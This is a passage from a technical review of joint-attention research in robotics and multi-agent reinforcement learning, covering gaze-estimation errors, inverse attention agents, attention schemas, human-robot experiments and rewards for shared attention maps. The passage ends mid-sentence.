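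Both studies define joint attention loosely. Kosmydel and colleagues count a moment as joint attention if parent and child focus on the same target, and in *Eyes on VLM* the researchers could derive some models' answers just by comparing two predicted gaze points. Parallel attention meets both criteria, so a robot using this software couldn't tell whether Ruth and Omar knew they were both watching the milk.

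### How a small angle becomes the wrong jar

*Eyes on VLM* also gives angular errors. The angular error is the angle at the person's head between the line to the model's point and the line to the annotated point, measured in the flat picture. A human annotator and the best specialised model both average 11.0°, Gemini 3.1 Pro averages 16.4° and ChatGPT-5.4 averages 22.4°. (*VL4Gaze* gives angular errors too, but calculates them from eight coarse directions, so its figures are on a different scale.)

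Suppose Ruth sits in front of a row of jars 15 centimetres apart and looks at the one straight ahead of her, 60 centimetres from her eyes. The camera looks straight down, so angles in the picture are also angles on the table. An error of θ in the robot's estimate of her gaze direction moves the estimated point along the row by 60 × tan θ centimetres. The halfway point to the next jar is 7.5 centimetres away, so any error above 7.1° puts the estimate closer to a jar she isn't looking at.

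| Angular error | Distance along the row | Nearest jar |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 1.0 cm | the right one |
| 11.0° | 11.7 cm | the next one |
| 16.4° | 17.7 cm | the next one |
| 22.4° | 24.7 cm | two along |

The jars would have to be about 24 centimetres apart for an error of 11° to be harmless, and twice as far apart if the row were twice as far away. These are average errors, so many estimates will be better and some much worse. If the camera faces Ruth from across the table, depth becomes a problem too, because two jars, one behind the other, can lie in almost the same direction in the picture.

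Knowing what Ruth is doing can make up for some of this. Suppose the robot's estimate falls between the salt and the sugar, 5° from the first and 9° from the second. Ruth is making a cake, so before looking at her the robot considered the sugar three times as likely as the salt. If its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 11°, the estimate favours the salt by a factor of exp((9² − 5²) / (2 × 11²)), or about 1.26. The sugar is still more likely, by 3 to 1.26, which gives it a probability of 70%.

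With a standard deviation of 2°, the same reading would favour the salt by about 1,100 to 1, and the robot should trust the reading whatever Ruth is baking. A robot with poor gaze estimates will therefore mostly act on its expectations, and it may seem to read gaze well as long as people do what it expects.

### Inferring attention from behaviour

An agent in a simulated world may have no face to look at. A designer with access to both agents can give the agent's attention weights directly to its partner. Otherwise, the partner has to infer what the agent is attending to from its actions.

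Long, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Attention Agents for Multi-Agent Systems*, trained agents to do this, in work they presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their agents are dots that move around a flat space containing landmarks and other agents. Each agent treats the things around it as possible goals. The training has three phases:

1. The agent learns to play by reinforcement learning. Its network gives the goals attention weights and chooses a movement from the weighted result. Changing the weights changes where the agent goes, so they are a reasonable record of what it is pursuing. The researchers store the weights along with what the agent observed at the time, and keep the most recent tenth of these records.
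2. A second network, the inverse attention network, learns from these records to work backwards. It takes in what an agent can see and what it has just done, and predicts the agent's weights.
3. The agent applies this second network to its teammates, as if it were in their position. A further layer combines its own weights with the ones it has inferred and produces revised weights, which now determine its movement. The agent then goes through another round of reinforcement learning.

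At the start of the third phase, the new layer passes the agent's own weights through unchanged and does not use its teammates' weights. The agent learns to let teammates influence its attention only if doing so improves its results.

For example, suppose two agents have to cover different landmarks. The first agent's attention weights are 0.5 for the left landmark, 0.3 for the middle and 0.2 for the right. From its teammate's movements, it infers that the teammate's weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If it has learned to subtract half of each of the teammate's weights from its own, it gets 0.15, 0.20 and 0.15, or 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 after rescaling. It now favours the middle landmark and leaves the left one to its teammate. The agent uses what it infers about its partner's attention to look elsewhere, as the pairs who divided up a visual search did.

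Long and colleagues compared these agents with five alternatives. MAPPO, IPPO and MAA2C are standard reinforcement-learning methods. A modified version of ToM2C tries to predict other agents' goals directly. Self-Att agents have attention weights but don't infer anyone else's, so they show how much of the improvement comes from the inference. All the methods had the same amount of training. The researchers then made up teams at random from a pool of agents trained in all six ways, with three separate training runs for each. The table gives average rewards for some of the games:

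| Game and role | MAPPO | IPPO | MAA2C | ToM2C (modified) | Self-Att | Inverse attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread: cover separate landmarks | 32 | 1 | 48 | 49 | 284 | 404 |
| Navigation: fast and slow agents cover landmarks | 251 | 230 | 280 | 249 | 328 | 498 |
| Grassland: sheep gather grass and avoid wolves | −85 | −87 | −71 | −62 | −10 | 29 |
| Adversary: wolves chase sheep | 49 | 25 | 109 | 62 | 108 | 110 |
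| Tag: wolves chase sheep as a team | 42 | 27 | 59 | 53 | 68 | 110 |

In Spread, most of the improvement over the standard methods came from giving the agents attention weights. Inferring teammates' weights added another 42%. It added about 50% in Navigation and more than 60% for the wolves in Tag, but almost nothing for the wolves in Adversary. This pattern makes sense because the agents infer the attention only of their own kind, and teammates share rewards in Navigation and Tag, while each wolf in Adversary earns points for its own catches.

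Two agents that each adjust to the other might both give up the same landmark at once, a problem like the one the card-choosing strangers had. Long and colleagues tested for this in Spread by replacing the agents in three-agent MAPPO teams with inverse attention agents, one at a time. The team's total reward rose from 149 with no replacements to 635 with one, 813 with two and 1,070 with three, so the benefit outweighed any such problem.

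The agents receive their teammates' past observations and actions, which is an unusual advantage. The benefit in Spread shrank when the agents could not see as far. At the shortest range, inverse attention agents scored 59 and MAPPO agents 53. In Grassland, at a medium range, the inverse attention sheep scored −20, worse than the Self-Att sheep's −2.

The inverse network identified the most heavily weighted goal with nearly 100% accuracy when checked against the weights of Self-Att agents, which have the same kind of attention. MAPPO agents and people have no such weights. With these partners, the agent estimates what its own weights would have been if it had behaved as they did. These estimates can still be useful, as the mixed teams show, but their accuracy can't be checked.

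The human experiment had only five participants, aged 21 to 28, who steered a dot with the arrow keys in teams with MAPPO, Self-Att or inverse attention agents. They played five rounds with each kind of agent in each of five roles, without knowing which kind they had. The inverse attention agents scored highest in four of the roles. In Spread they averaged 332, compared with 272 for the Self-Att agents and 17 for the MAPPO agents. In the fifth role, the wolf in Grassland, the Self-Att agents scored 198 and the inverse attention agents 186.

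Long and colleagues base their conclusion that their agents cooperate better with people on the agents' own rewards. They report people's scores only as one average per role (116 in Spread), not broken down by the kind of partner. Each player in Spread earns points for the landmark it occupies, so an agent could do well by reaching a landmark before the person does. Although the experiment shows that the agents play well alongside people, it doesn't establish that their human partners play better as a result.

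An agent might also infer its partner's beliefs from behaviour. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) built agents that represent their own beliefs and goals separately from their partner's. These agents infer the partner's beliefs only from its visible actions, then plan by considering how its actions might combine with their own. They collided less and duplicated less work than agents without this ability. Estimating beliefs could help where estimating attention would not, for instance if Omar is looking at the cupboard because he wrongly thinks the sugar is in it.

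### Agents with a model of attention

The inverse attention agents learn to read others from records of their own attention. People may do something similar, according to attention schema theory, an older idea from neuroscience developed by Michael Graziano and colleagues. The theory holds that the brain controls its attention with the help of an attention schema, a simplified model that describes what attention is doing and predicts what it will do next. It also holds that people use the same machinery to track what others are attending to. If so, giving an agent a model of its own attention might make it a better partner.

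*Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) tested five designs. All five had an attention mechanism, and four also had a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next. The recurrent network came before the attention mechanism in one design, after it in another and alongside it in a third. In the fourth, it served as an attention schema, which learned to predict the attention mechanism's output, with a penalty equal to the squared error, and could switch off individual attention scores.

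The agents played two cooperative games. In one, they had to keep away from randomly moving ghosts, and every agent lost points for each ghost that any of them could see. In the other, two agents cleaned a maze together. The agents with an attention schema did best in both, but Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantages "marginal". They also didn't measure whether any agent was better at working out what its teammates were attending to. An agent that controls its own attention better might avoid more ghosts even if it ignores its teammates.

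Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied this using an adapted version of Liu and colleagues' design. They first trained networks to sort photographs into two kinds, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. They then recorded the attention scores of some of these networks, the senders, and made a scrambled copy of each record. Other networks, the receivers, were trained to tell the real records from the scrambled ones. The sender, the receiver, both or neither could have an attention schema.

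Receivers with a schema were more accurate. More surprisingly, senders with a schema were also easier to judge. Farrell and colleagues had predicted this from earlier work in which networks trained to predict their own inner activity made that activity simpler and more regular. In a third experiment, two networks had to predict each other to paint a scene together, and they did better with schemas. A control experiment indicated that the benefit didn't come simply from having a more complex network, since it appeared only in tasks that involved judging or predicting attention.

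These are early results from simple tasks. The receivers got the senders' attention scores directly and only had to classify them as shuffled or not, which is much easier than working out from Ruth's behaviour that she wants the sugar. The finding about senders may be more useful for coordination, because it suggests that designers can also make an agent's attention easier to read.

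## Making a robot follow, direct and check attention

A robot may be able to read a person's attention without the person knowing what the robot is attending to. Koller (2023), in *Enabling joint attention in human robot interaction*, argues that the robot has to signal its own attention as well as read people's cues. It also has to check whether its signals worked, which researchers were slower to study than the other two skills.

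### Two early approaches

One approach was to program the skills separately, in roughly the order children acquire them. *Imitation and Mechanisms of Joint Attention* (Scassellati, 1999) planned four stages for Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT with a head, torso and arms: making eye contact, following gaze, pointing to ask for something, and pointing to show something. For gaze following, Cog would start with the method nine-month-old infants use and move on to more accurate ones later.

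Only parts of this existed at the time. Cog's vision system found faces by comparing the brightness of different regions, such as the forehead and the temple, then turned towards the face and took a close-up of an eye. This worked in 131 of 140 trials with seven people. Cog also taught itself in about three hours to reach for things it saw, and it nodded or shook its head when a person or a stuffed animal did. But Scassellati was still working on how the robot could tell whether a person was looking at it, so even the first stage was incomplete.

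The other approach was to let the robot learn from interaction. Nagai, Hosoda and Asada, in *How does an infant acquire the ability of joint attention?* (2003), built a robot that learned to look where its caregiver was looking without being told whether it had picked the right object. It looked at whatever caught its attention, often the wrong object, and learned from those cases too. Nagai and colleagues expected the wrong cases to drop out as statistical outliers.

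Suppose the caregiver turns her head 30° to the left. The object she is looking at is always in that direction, while the objects that distract the robot may be anywhere. Over many trials with her head in that position, the robot repeatedly looks in the correct direction, and its mistakes are scattered across others. The method would work less well in a room where a bright lamp always stood in the same place.

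Kaplan and Hafner consider this a useful account of how a robot could learn to interpret gaze, but object that it covers only part of joint attention. The robot learned to follow the caregiver's gaze, but it could not direct her attention or check that she knew they were looking at the same thing.

### One episode, step by step

Huang and Thomaz, in *Effects of Responding to, Initiating and Ensuring Joint Attention in Human-Robot Interaction* (2011), divide joint attention into three skills. Responding means following someone's gaze or gestures to what they are attending to. Initiating means directing someone's attention to something. Ensuring means monitoring the partner to check that they reach and maintain joint attention. As far as Huang and Thomaz knew, nobody had explicitly studied ensuring in robots before.

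They describe a typical episode in five steps:

1. The two partners connect, so that each is aware of the other and expects an interaction.
2. The initiator turns to the object and draws attention to it by pointing, speaking or both.
3. The other partner responds by attending to the object.
4. The initiator looks back and forth between the partner and the object to check the response. If the partner isn't attending, the initiator tries something stronger, such as a bigger gesture or a sound.
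5. Both are now attending to the object and they carry on, with the initiator repeating the check from time to time.

Huang and Thomaz turn the initiator's side of this into a finite-state machine, a program that moves between a fixed set of states when certain conditions are met. After connecting, the program uses the first signal on its list and checks whether the partner is attending. If so, the attempt has succeeded. Otherwise, the program tries the next signal and checks again, until it succeeds or runs out of signals.

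Suppose the kitchen robot detects a tea towel beside a lit burner while Ruth is chopping onions. It turns to her and says her name, and she looks up. It looks at the towel, then back at Ruth, who has returned to her onions. The first signal has failed, so the robot looks at the towel again and points. Ruth turns to the stove but looks at the kettle, so the check fails again. The robot points and says, "The towel is next to the flame." Ruth looks at the towel, the check succeeds, and she moves it. If she had ignored the third signal too, the episode would have ended in failure, and the robot would need a fallback chosen by its designer, such as turning off the gas.

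An example with invented numbers shows how much the check matters. Suppose a look directs Ruth's attention to the towel 50% of the time, pointing works 70% of the time, and pointing with speech works 90% of the time, regardless of earlier attempts. A robot that looks once and never checks succeeds half the time. A robot that checks perfectly and tries the next signal after each failure fails only if all three signals fail, or 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 1.5% of the time. But if the check wrongly passes one failed attempt in five, perhaps because the robot mistakes the kettle for the towel, the success rate drops from 98.5% to about 87%. Nearly all the failures then happen because the robot wrongly concludes that it has succeeded and stops trying. An error rate of one in five is plausible, given how often gaze models pick the wrong object.

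If the robot visibly turns back to Ruth after she has looked at the towel, and their eyes meet, she can also tell that it knows what she has seen. A robot with a wide-angle camera could check her gaze without moving its head, but she wouldn't know that it had checked, which would leave them closer to the people on either side of Peacocke's pane of glass.

### Showing people what the robot has understood

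Huang and Thomaz's first experiment tested responding to joint attention. Their robot, Simon, had a head, a torso, two arms and ears that lit up. It recognised a small set of spoken phrases and a paper pointer that participants held. It didn't read gaze, because the eye tracker Huang and Thomaz tried restricted people's movements too much.

The participants sat across a table from Simon and taught it about three objects, first by colour ("This is a yellow object") and then by name ("The yellow object is a banana"). Simon could learn an object's name only if it had already learned the colour, so an unnoticed failure in the first phase prevented it from learning the name in the second. At any time, participants could test Simon by asking it to point to one of the objects.

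Huang and Thomaz recruited 24 people but discarded four sessions because of technical failures, leaving 20 students in two groups of ten. In one group, the robot Simon looked at the object a student pointed to or mentioned. If the student used a label Simon hadn't learned, it kept looking at the student, unless the student was testing it on that label, in which case it looked across all the objects. In the other group, Simon looked at the student throughout the teaching. In both groups its ears blinked when it heard speech, but the students knew this didn't mean it had understood.

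The table gives the mean for each group, with the standard deviation in brackets. The last column recalculates each t value from these figures.

| Measure | Simon looked at the object | Simon looked at the student | Printed t | Recalculated t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors while teaching | 0.2 (0.42) | 2.9 (2.51) | 4.98 | 3.4 |
| Steps before recovering from an error | 4 (2.83) | 22.56 (35.47) | 10.27 | 1.6 |
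| Unnecessary repeated labels | 2.8 (3.74) | 7.8 (10.69) | 6.00 | 1.4 |
| Requests for confirmation | 4.5 (1.18) | 9.8 (5.98) | 6.27 | 2.7 |

The errors began with recognition failures, which could happen in either group because Simon's gaze didn't improve its hearing or its ability to detect the pointer. Huang and Thomaz counted an error when a student asked about a label that Simon had failed to learn, or taught a label that didn't match the object. A student who said "This is a yellow object" and saw that Simon didn't look at the banana could repeat the sentence. Students in the group without this cue often went on too quickly and discovered the failure later.

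The requests for confirmation fit this explanation. With six labels to teach, a student who tested each one once would make six requests. Students who could see Simon respond made fewer, and most said they used its head or eyes to judge whether it had learned. Students in the other group reported that they were frustrated, had trouble telling what Simon had learned, or felt ignored.

Students in both groups looked back and forth between the object and Simon's face, so they were doing the checking themselves and Simon only had to give them something to check. Another signal might have worked as well, such as a lamp beside each object that lit up when Simon recognised it. Huang and Thomaz leave open whether people would benefit as much if Simon responded by flashing its ears.

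The statistics are weaker than they appear in print. For two groups of ten, t is the difference between the means divided by √((s₁² + s₂²)/10), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and a value above about 2.1 is significant at the usual 5% level. None of the four printed values matches this formula. The values for errors and confirmations match if the standard deviations are not squared, which may be how the mistake arose. After recalculation, the differences in errors and confirmations are still significant, but those in recovery and repeated labels are not.

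Another problem is that the recovery figure for the group that saw Simon respond probably describes only two people. The ten students in that group averaged 0.2 errors, or two in total, and the standard deviation implies that two different students made one each. The experiment provides reasonable evidence that a visible response prevents errors and reduces the need for confirmation, at least among students on one campus, but little evidence about how quickly people recover.

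### Judging a robot that checks

In the second experiment, which was about ensuring joint attention, fifteen people watched videos of the robot Simon rather than interacting with it. They ranked different versions of its behaviour in three scenes. In the first, Simon was presenting a poster when its listener's phone rang and the listener walked away. In the second, it had a message for a man who had just spilled his coffee. In the third, it was directing someone to the toilets. The full version waited for the listener to come back or for the man to finish cleaning up, and looked at the person from time to time. Other versions left out some or all of these behaviours. In one, Simon kept presenting after the listener had left.

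All 15 judged that Bob would take in the message best when Simon waited for him. Asked which behaviour they would design into a robot, 14 chose the full version for the presentation and for Bob's message, and 13 chose it for the directions. Huang and Thomaz used videos so that they could study the behaviour without first solving how a robot perceives people's attention. They therefore collected opinions about scripted scenes and didn't measure whether anyone remembered more of a presentation or found the toilets faster.

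The experiment also doesn't settle how often a robot should check a person's attention. One viewer described the glances in the directions scene as "unnecessary head turns", and Huang and Thomaz list timing as an open question. They also ask what a robot should do with a group, where having most people's attention may be enough.

### Adding one glance at a time

*Levels of joint attention* (van Osch, 2023), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested whether people perform a task better when a robot uses more of these behaviours. Thirty adults played a guessing game with MiRo-E, a robot that looks like a small animal. Nine objects lay half a metre apart in a grid on the floor between the player and the robot. The robot had secretly selected one, and it moved its head from object to object in a fixed pattern. When it reached the selected object, it gave a hint and then continued.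 The player could stop the game at any point and make a single guess.

Each person played three five-round games, one with each type of hint, and van Osch balanced the order across players. In the simplest hint, the robot looked up and made eye contact, so the player had to work out which object it had just been looking at. The second added a look back at the object, and the third added eye contact again after that look. Van Osch calls these monitoring, mutual and shared attention, terms that Siposova and Carpenter also use but define differently.

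| Hint | Mean time per game, without hints | Mean hints needed | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye contact | 112 seconds | 13.0 | 64% |
| Eye contact, look at object | 86 seconds | 10.5 | 71% |
| Eye contact, look at object, eye contact | 73 seconds | 9.9 | 73% |

People were faster and needed fewer hints with the fullest type of hint than with the simplest. Both differences were statistically significant, but none of the differences between neighbouring types were. The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The type of hint also made no detectable difference to how much people liked the robot or saw it as a social being.

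Van Osch points out that the fuller hints involved more looking at the object and so gave players more information, which makes it hard to credit the improvement to jointness. The best test of jointness is the comparison between the second and third types, because the third adds only a glance that confirms contact without indicating the object again. Players given that glance took 13 seconds less and needed about half a hint fewer, but neither difference was significant. With 30 players, the study could easily have missed a small benefit. Van Osch calculates that its chance of detecting an effect of the size it found was 59% for time and 29% for hints.

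The robot also couldn't detect whether its hints had worked. Players wore eye-tracking glasses, but the software used them only to detect whether a player was looking at the robot. If someone followed its gaze to the wrong object and then looked up, the robot would complete the "shared attention" hint just as it would for the right object. In Huang and Thomaz's terms, the robot appeared to check the player's attention but didn't check which object the player had looked at.

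Practice and motor noise also complicate the results. Players' accuracy rose from 61% in the first game to 80% in the third, a larger change than any due to the type of hint. Balancing the order of the hints stops practice from favouring one type, but differences between types are still harder to detect. MiRo-E's motors were loud, and any hint interrupted the search pattern and changed the sound. Players may therefore have listened for hints instead of watching for them, which could have hidden some of the benefit of the fuller hints.

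### A robot that selects its own focus

In these experiments, a person, a script or a random draw determined what the robot attended to. *Context-Awareness and Biologically Inspired Behaviour Based on Attention Mechanisms* (García-Martínez, Maroto-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that selects the robot's focus based on what it detects and currently needs. The system runs on Mini, a desktop robot from the University Carlos III of Madrid, intended mainly for older people.

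Mini's camera software detects objects, faces and the direction of people's heads. The robot also has a microphone, touch sensors and a reader for radio tags attached to objects. A separate program simulates hunger, thirst and boredom, which rise at fixed rates. Each triggers a request when it reaches 30 out of 100, after 750 seconds for hunger, 500 for thirst and 300 for boredom.

The system selects its focus in four steps:

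1. It gives each detection a base weight: 1.0 for the head direction of someone facing away from the robot, 0.7 for a face and 0.5 for an object. Head direction gets 0 if the person is facing the robot.
2. It groups detections that belong together, so that a face and a head direction become one person.
3. It multiplies the total base weight of each group by a priority that changes over time. The priority falls while something stays in view, so that one thing doesn't hold the robot's attention indefinitely. It rises for the nearest person, for anyone making eye contact, and for objects that would meet a current need.
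4. The group with the highest result becomes the focus of attention, and the robot turns towards the detection within it that has the highest base weight.

Suppose Omar has been sitting near Mini for a while, facing away, and his priority has fallen to 0.5. His score is 0.5 × (1.0 + 0.7) = 0.85. A teddy bear with a priority of 1 scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Mini's hunger has passed 30, which has raised a doughnut's priority to 2. The doughnut scores 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 and becomes the focus. (The priorities here are invented, but the base weights are Mini's.) Mini moves its eyes first, then its head and, if necessary, its body. It points at the doughnut and asks for it, saying where it is from Omar's point of view.

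The words come from templates with gaps for the object and its position. García-Martínez and colleagues decided against a large language model because it would need more computing power than Mini has, respond too slowly, and usually require an internet connection. They set the weights partly by trial and error, and haven't yet tested how much the robot's behaviour depends on them.

In an earlier study of responding, *Analyzing the Impact of Responding to Joint Attention on the User Perception*, García-Martínez, Gamboa-Montero and colleagues (2024) had people play the game "Odds and Evens" against a robot to see how a responsive joint attention system affected their view of it. The 2026 study was mainly about initiating joint attention. It used videos of three scenes in which Mini needed something to play with, drink or eat, and a person handed it one of two objects on the table. An orange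 Mini used the full system, while a blue one had the same needs but couldn't see the objects, so it asked in general terms and moved at random.

The 133 participants watched both robots and rated them on seven-point scales. The orange robot scored 5.28 for sociability and the blue one 3.64. The orange robot also scored higher for agency (3.87 against 3.11), which covers qualities such as intelligence, and for seeming alive (4.91 against 3.80). But it looked, pointed, named the object and said where it was, all at once, so the ratings don't show which of these mattered. The colours might also have influenced the ratings. Random movement can also pass for a signal, since 34 of the 133 participants thought the blue robot had looked at or pointed to what it needed.

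The person in the videos always handed over the right object, so the study couldn't show whether the signals helped. The signals also had little ambiguity to resolve, because only one of the two objects on the table ever met Mini's need. Anyone who heard Mini ask for a drink could see that it meant the bottle. Looking and pointing would be more useful with two bottles on the table, a case that García-Martínez and colleagues say they haven't yet considered. They plan to measure whether the robot's behaviour changes what people do.

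## Rewarding agents for attending to the same things

Mini's programmers decided when it should look, point and speak. Learning agents might discover similar behaviour if it earned them more reward. One group of researchers tested this by giving agents an alarm that could bring a partner to help. Another group rewarded agents for having similar attention maps, and these agents learned to cooperate on a task that agents without the reward never mastered.

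### Learning to answer an alarm

In *Attention manipulation in reinforcement learning agents*, Corcoll, Makkeh and colleagues (2019) wanted agents to learn what Kaplan and Hafner call directing attention. They argue that agents will learn it only if the task makes it worthwhile. The agents must be able to signal, have different knowledge or skills, see only part of their surroundings, have too little time and share at least some goals. If Ruth and Omar could each see the whole kitchen and had all evening to cook, neither would need to call the other over.

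The researchers built two grid games for pairs of agents. In Mining World, the agents carry two kinds of resource from mines to a store whose stocks steadily run down. They earn extra for unloading at the same time. This is hard to coordinate because each agent sees only a small part of the grid and the mines release resources at random. A signal goes out whenever an agent's basket is full. In Fort World, the agents gather food and defend a fort that an enemy can destroy in twenty steps, and a signal goes out when an agent sees an enemy.

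To measure the signal's influence, Corcoll and colleagues compare the partner's probabilities for each action given the signal with those it would have had without it, keeping the rest of what it sees the same. They use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities with and without the signal. Suppose the partner heads for the fort 80% of the time with the signal and 30% without it. The divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the signal made no difference, the divergence would be 0.

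In Mining World, pairs unloaded together more often when they had the signal than when they didn't. In Fort World, pairs with the signal learned to defeat enemies and gather food sooner, and they survived longer early in training. The researchers were surprised that one agent in a pair consistently influenced the other more. The pair had apparently settled who leads, which the two strangers with the cards could not do in advance.

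These agents learned to respond to signals but not to send them, because the game did the sending. Similarly, if Ruth burns the toast and the smoke alarm brings Omar running, she hasn't directed his attention. Corcoll and colleagues acknowledged this and hoped to let later agents choose when to signal. They also treated an agent's location as the focus of its attention, so they actually measured a change in the partner's behavior.

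### From the grid to an action

Lee, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning*, rewarded agents for having similar attention maps rather than giving them a signal. As far as they knew, they were the first to use joint attention to help learning agents coordinate.

Their agents move around small grids containing walls, other agents and objects such as coins or berries. Each agent sees the whole grid as a coded picture that gives the type and colour of whatever is in each square. It then chooses an action in five steps:

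1. A layer of the network turns the picture into a list of features for each square.
2. The network adds a code for the square's position, so that later steps can tell where the features came from.
3. It computes two further lists for each square. The key describes what the square offers, and the value holds the information that the square can pass on.
4. The agent's memory of what has happened so far produces a query, which describes what the agent is looking for. The network scores each square by multiplying the query by the square's key, number by number, and adding up the results. It then turns the scores into the attention map.
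5. The network adds up the squares' values in proportion to their weights. This total, together with the agent's own position and direction, updates the memory, and the memory determines the action.

For example, suppose each key has only two numbers, with (2, 0) for the stag, (0, 2) for a berry and (0, 0) for a wall. If the query is (1.5, 0), the scores are 3, 0 and 0, and the stag gets 91% of the weight. If the agent's memory changes and the query becomes (0, 1.5), the berry gets 91% instead, even though the picture is the same. Lee and colleagues' agents use keys with 16 numbers, and four sets of keys and queries produce four maps at once.

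The design follows *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019), which used attention as a bottleneck so that people could see what information an agent relied on when playing Atari games. Apart from its own position and direction, an agent built this way receives only the information that passes through the weighted total. A heavy weight on the stag is therefore better evidence that the agent is using information about the stag than it would be in a network with many routes from picture to action. The evidence still isn't conclusive, because the first step mixes information from neighbouring squares, so an agent might learn about the stag by attending to the square next to it.

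### A reward for similar maps

At each step, Lee and colleagues average an agent's four maps into one and compare it with every other agent's average. They use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of two maps is from the average of the pair:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

D is the same KL divergence as before. The result is 0 if the maps are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, if they don't overlap at all.

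Suppose the grid has only three squares, containing a stag, a berry and a wall. One agent's map is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), so it attends mostly to the stag, and the other's is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), so it attends mostly to the berry. The average of the two maps is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The first agent's divergence from the average is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1), or about 0.31 nats. The second agent's divergence is the same, so their mean, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is also about 0.31 nats.

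If the other agent's map were (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), both agents would attend mostly to the stag. The average of the two maps would be (0.75, 0.15, 0.1). The two divergences from that average would be about 0.011 and 0.009 nats, and the result would be about 0.01 nats.

The added reward is minus the sum of these divergences over all agents j and k:

r = −Σⱼ Σₖ JSD(Aⱼ, Aₖ)

The double sum counts each pair twice, once in each order, and comparing an agent with itself adds nothing. The reward is therefore about −0.62 for the agents watching different things and −0.02 for the agents both watching the stag. Every agent receives this same reward, multiplied by a weight β, on top of its reward from the game.

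Because attention is erratic at the start of training, the reward's weight, β, begins at 0 and rises steadily to 0.01 over the first 200,000 steps. At full weight, agents watching different things each lose 0.0062 points per step. Over 100 such steps, each loses 0.62 points, less than the value of one berry, so the reward is a small incentive compared with what the agents can earn from the game.

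It also takes little computation, since the agents produce the maps anyway. An earlier method by Natasha Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for influencing each other's actions. That method needed many extra runs of the agents' networks at each step to predict how other agents would have responded to different actions. The choice of divergence seems to matter little. In one of the games, KL divergence gave similar results, as did a version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence that ignored small weights.

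However, the formula doesn't specify what the agents should attend to. Two agents attending only to the same wall would get the full reward, as would two that spread their attention evenly over the grid. The game's own rewards have to give the agents a reason to attend to the stag. The bottleneck probably helps, because an agent that attends only to a wall gets little information about the rest of the grid.

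### Why they used a reward instead of a constraint

Lee and colleagues rewarded agents for having similar attention maps rather than requiring the maps to match at every step, so that agents could attend to different things when the benefit outweighed the lost reward.

Suppose one agent has to find its way around a wall while the other watches the stag. Looking for the gap might take five steps, and at 0.0062 points per step, each agent would lose about 0.03 points. If this helps them catch the stag, each gains 5. A strict constraint would force either the first agent to ignore the gap or the other to stop watching the stag.

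Using a reward also means that the agents learn to match their attention indirectly. They train with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. An attention map isn't an action, and the researchers compute the divergence from stored maps after the agents have acted. Training therefore favours actions that lead to situations where the maps are similar, rather than pulling one map directly towards the other. The maps change too, because the same network produces both the maps and the actions.

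This leaves open another explanation for some of the gains. If agents mostly attend to the area around themselves, their maps will become more similar when they stand close together. The reward for matching could then work partly as a reward for staying close, which is useful when the task requires them to meet. A comparison with a direct reward for being close would help settle this, but Lee and colleagues didn't include one.

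### How a shared focus could speed up learning

Agents that learn by trial and error have to find a good joint action by chance before they can learn to repeat it. This gets harder as the team grows. If each agent has five possible actions, two agents have 25 combinations, three have 125 and ten have nearly 10 million.

In the stag hunt, a standard example from game theory, two hunters can each catch something small alone or catch a stag together, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. In Lee and colleagues' version, a berry gives one point to the agent that collects it, while a stag gives five points to each agent. To catch the stag, one agent must stand next to it while the other collects it. Lee and colleagues argue that agents are more likely to try this at the same time if they are both attending to the stag.

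An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose each agent attends to the stag 10% of the time and acts on it during half of that time, so each acts on it in 5% of steps. If their attention is independent, they both act on it in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of steps, or once every 400. If they always attend to it at the same time, they both act on it in 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5% of steps, or once every 40.

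The agents' attempts on the stag coincide ten times as often, although neither agent acts on it more often than before. The gain is larger for things that agents rarely attend to, and would be a hundredfold if they attended to the stag only 1% of the time. It is smaller if their attention matches imperfectly. For example, if the second agent attends to the stag in only 40% of the steps in which the first does, they act together in 1% of steps.

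Shared attention also raises the expected reward for hunting the stag. With independent attention, when an agent goes for the stag, its partner joins in only 5% of the time, so the attempt is worth 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 points on average, less than the 1 point the agent could get from a berry. With shared attention, the partner joins in half the time, and the attempt is worth 2.5 points. The break-even point is 20%. Agents whose partners join in less often than that will tend to learn to leave stags alone, which gives them even fewer chances to discover that hunting together scores more.

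*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same trap. In its example, two agents each choose among three actions. They earn 3 if both choose A and lose 6 if only one does, so choosing A is worthwhile only if the partner chooses it at least two fifths of the time. Agents that start by choosing at random pick A a third of the time, so both tend to learn to avoid the best joint action.

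The calculation leaves out a lot, including the stag's movement and the many steps the agents may need to reach it. Shared attention would also be unhelpful if both agents attended to the same berry, since only one could collect it.

### Results in four games

Lee and colleagues tested the method in the stag game, StagHunt, and in three others. In Meetup, three agents must gather at one of several landmarks. They earn reward for moving towards the landmark closest to all three, which can change as they move, and a bonus when they all arrive. In ColorGather, the agents collect coins and earn reward for those that match the colour the team has collected most. In TaskList, an agent must complete six steps in order, starting with picking up a key and opening a door. It doesn't need a partner, but the sequence is hard to discover by chance.

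In the three cooperative games, they compared agents that received the matching reward with three alternatives:

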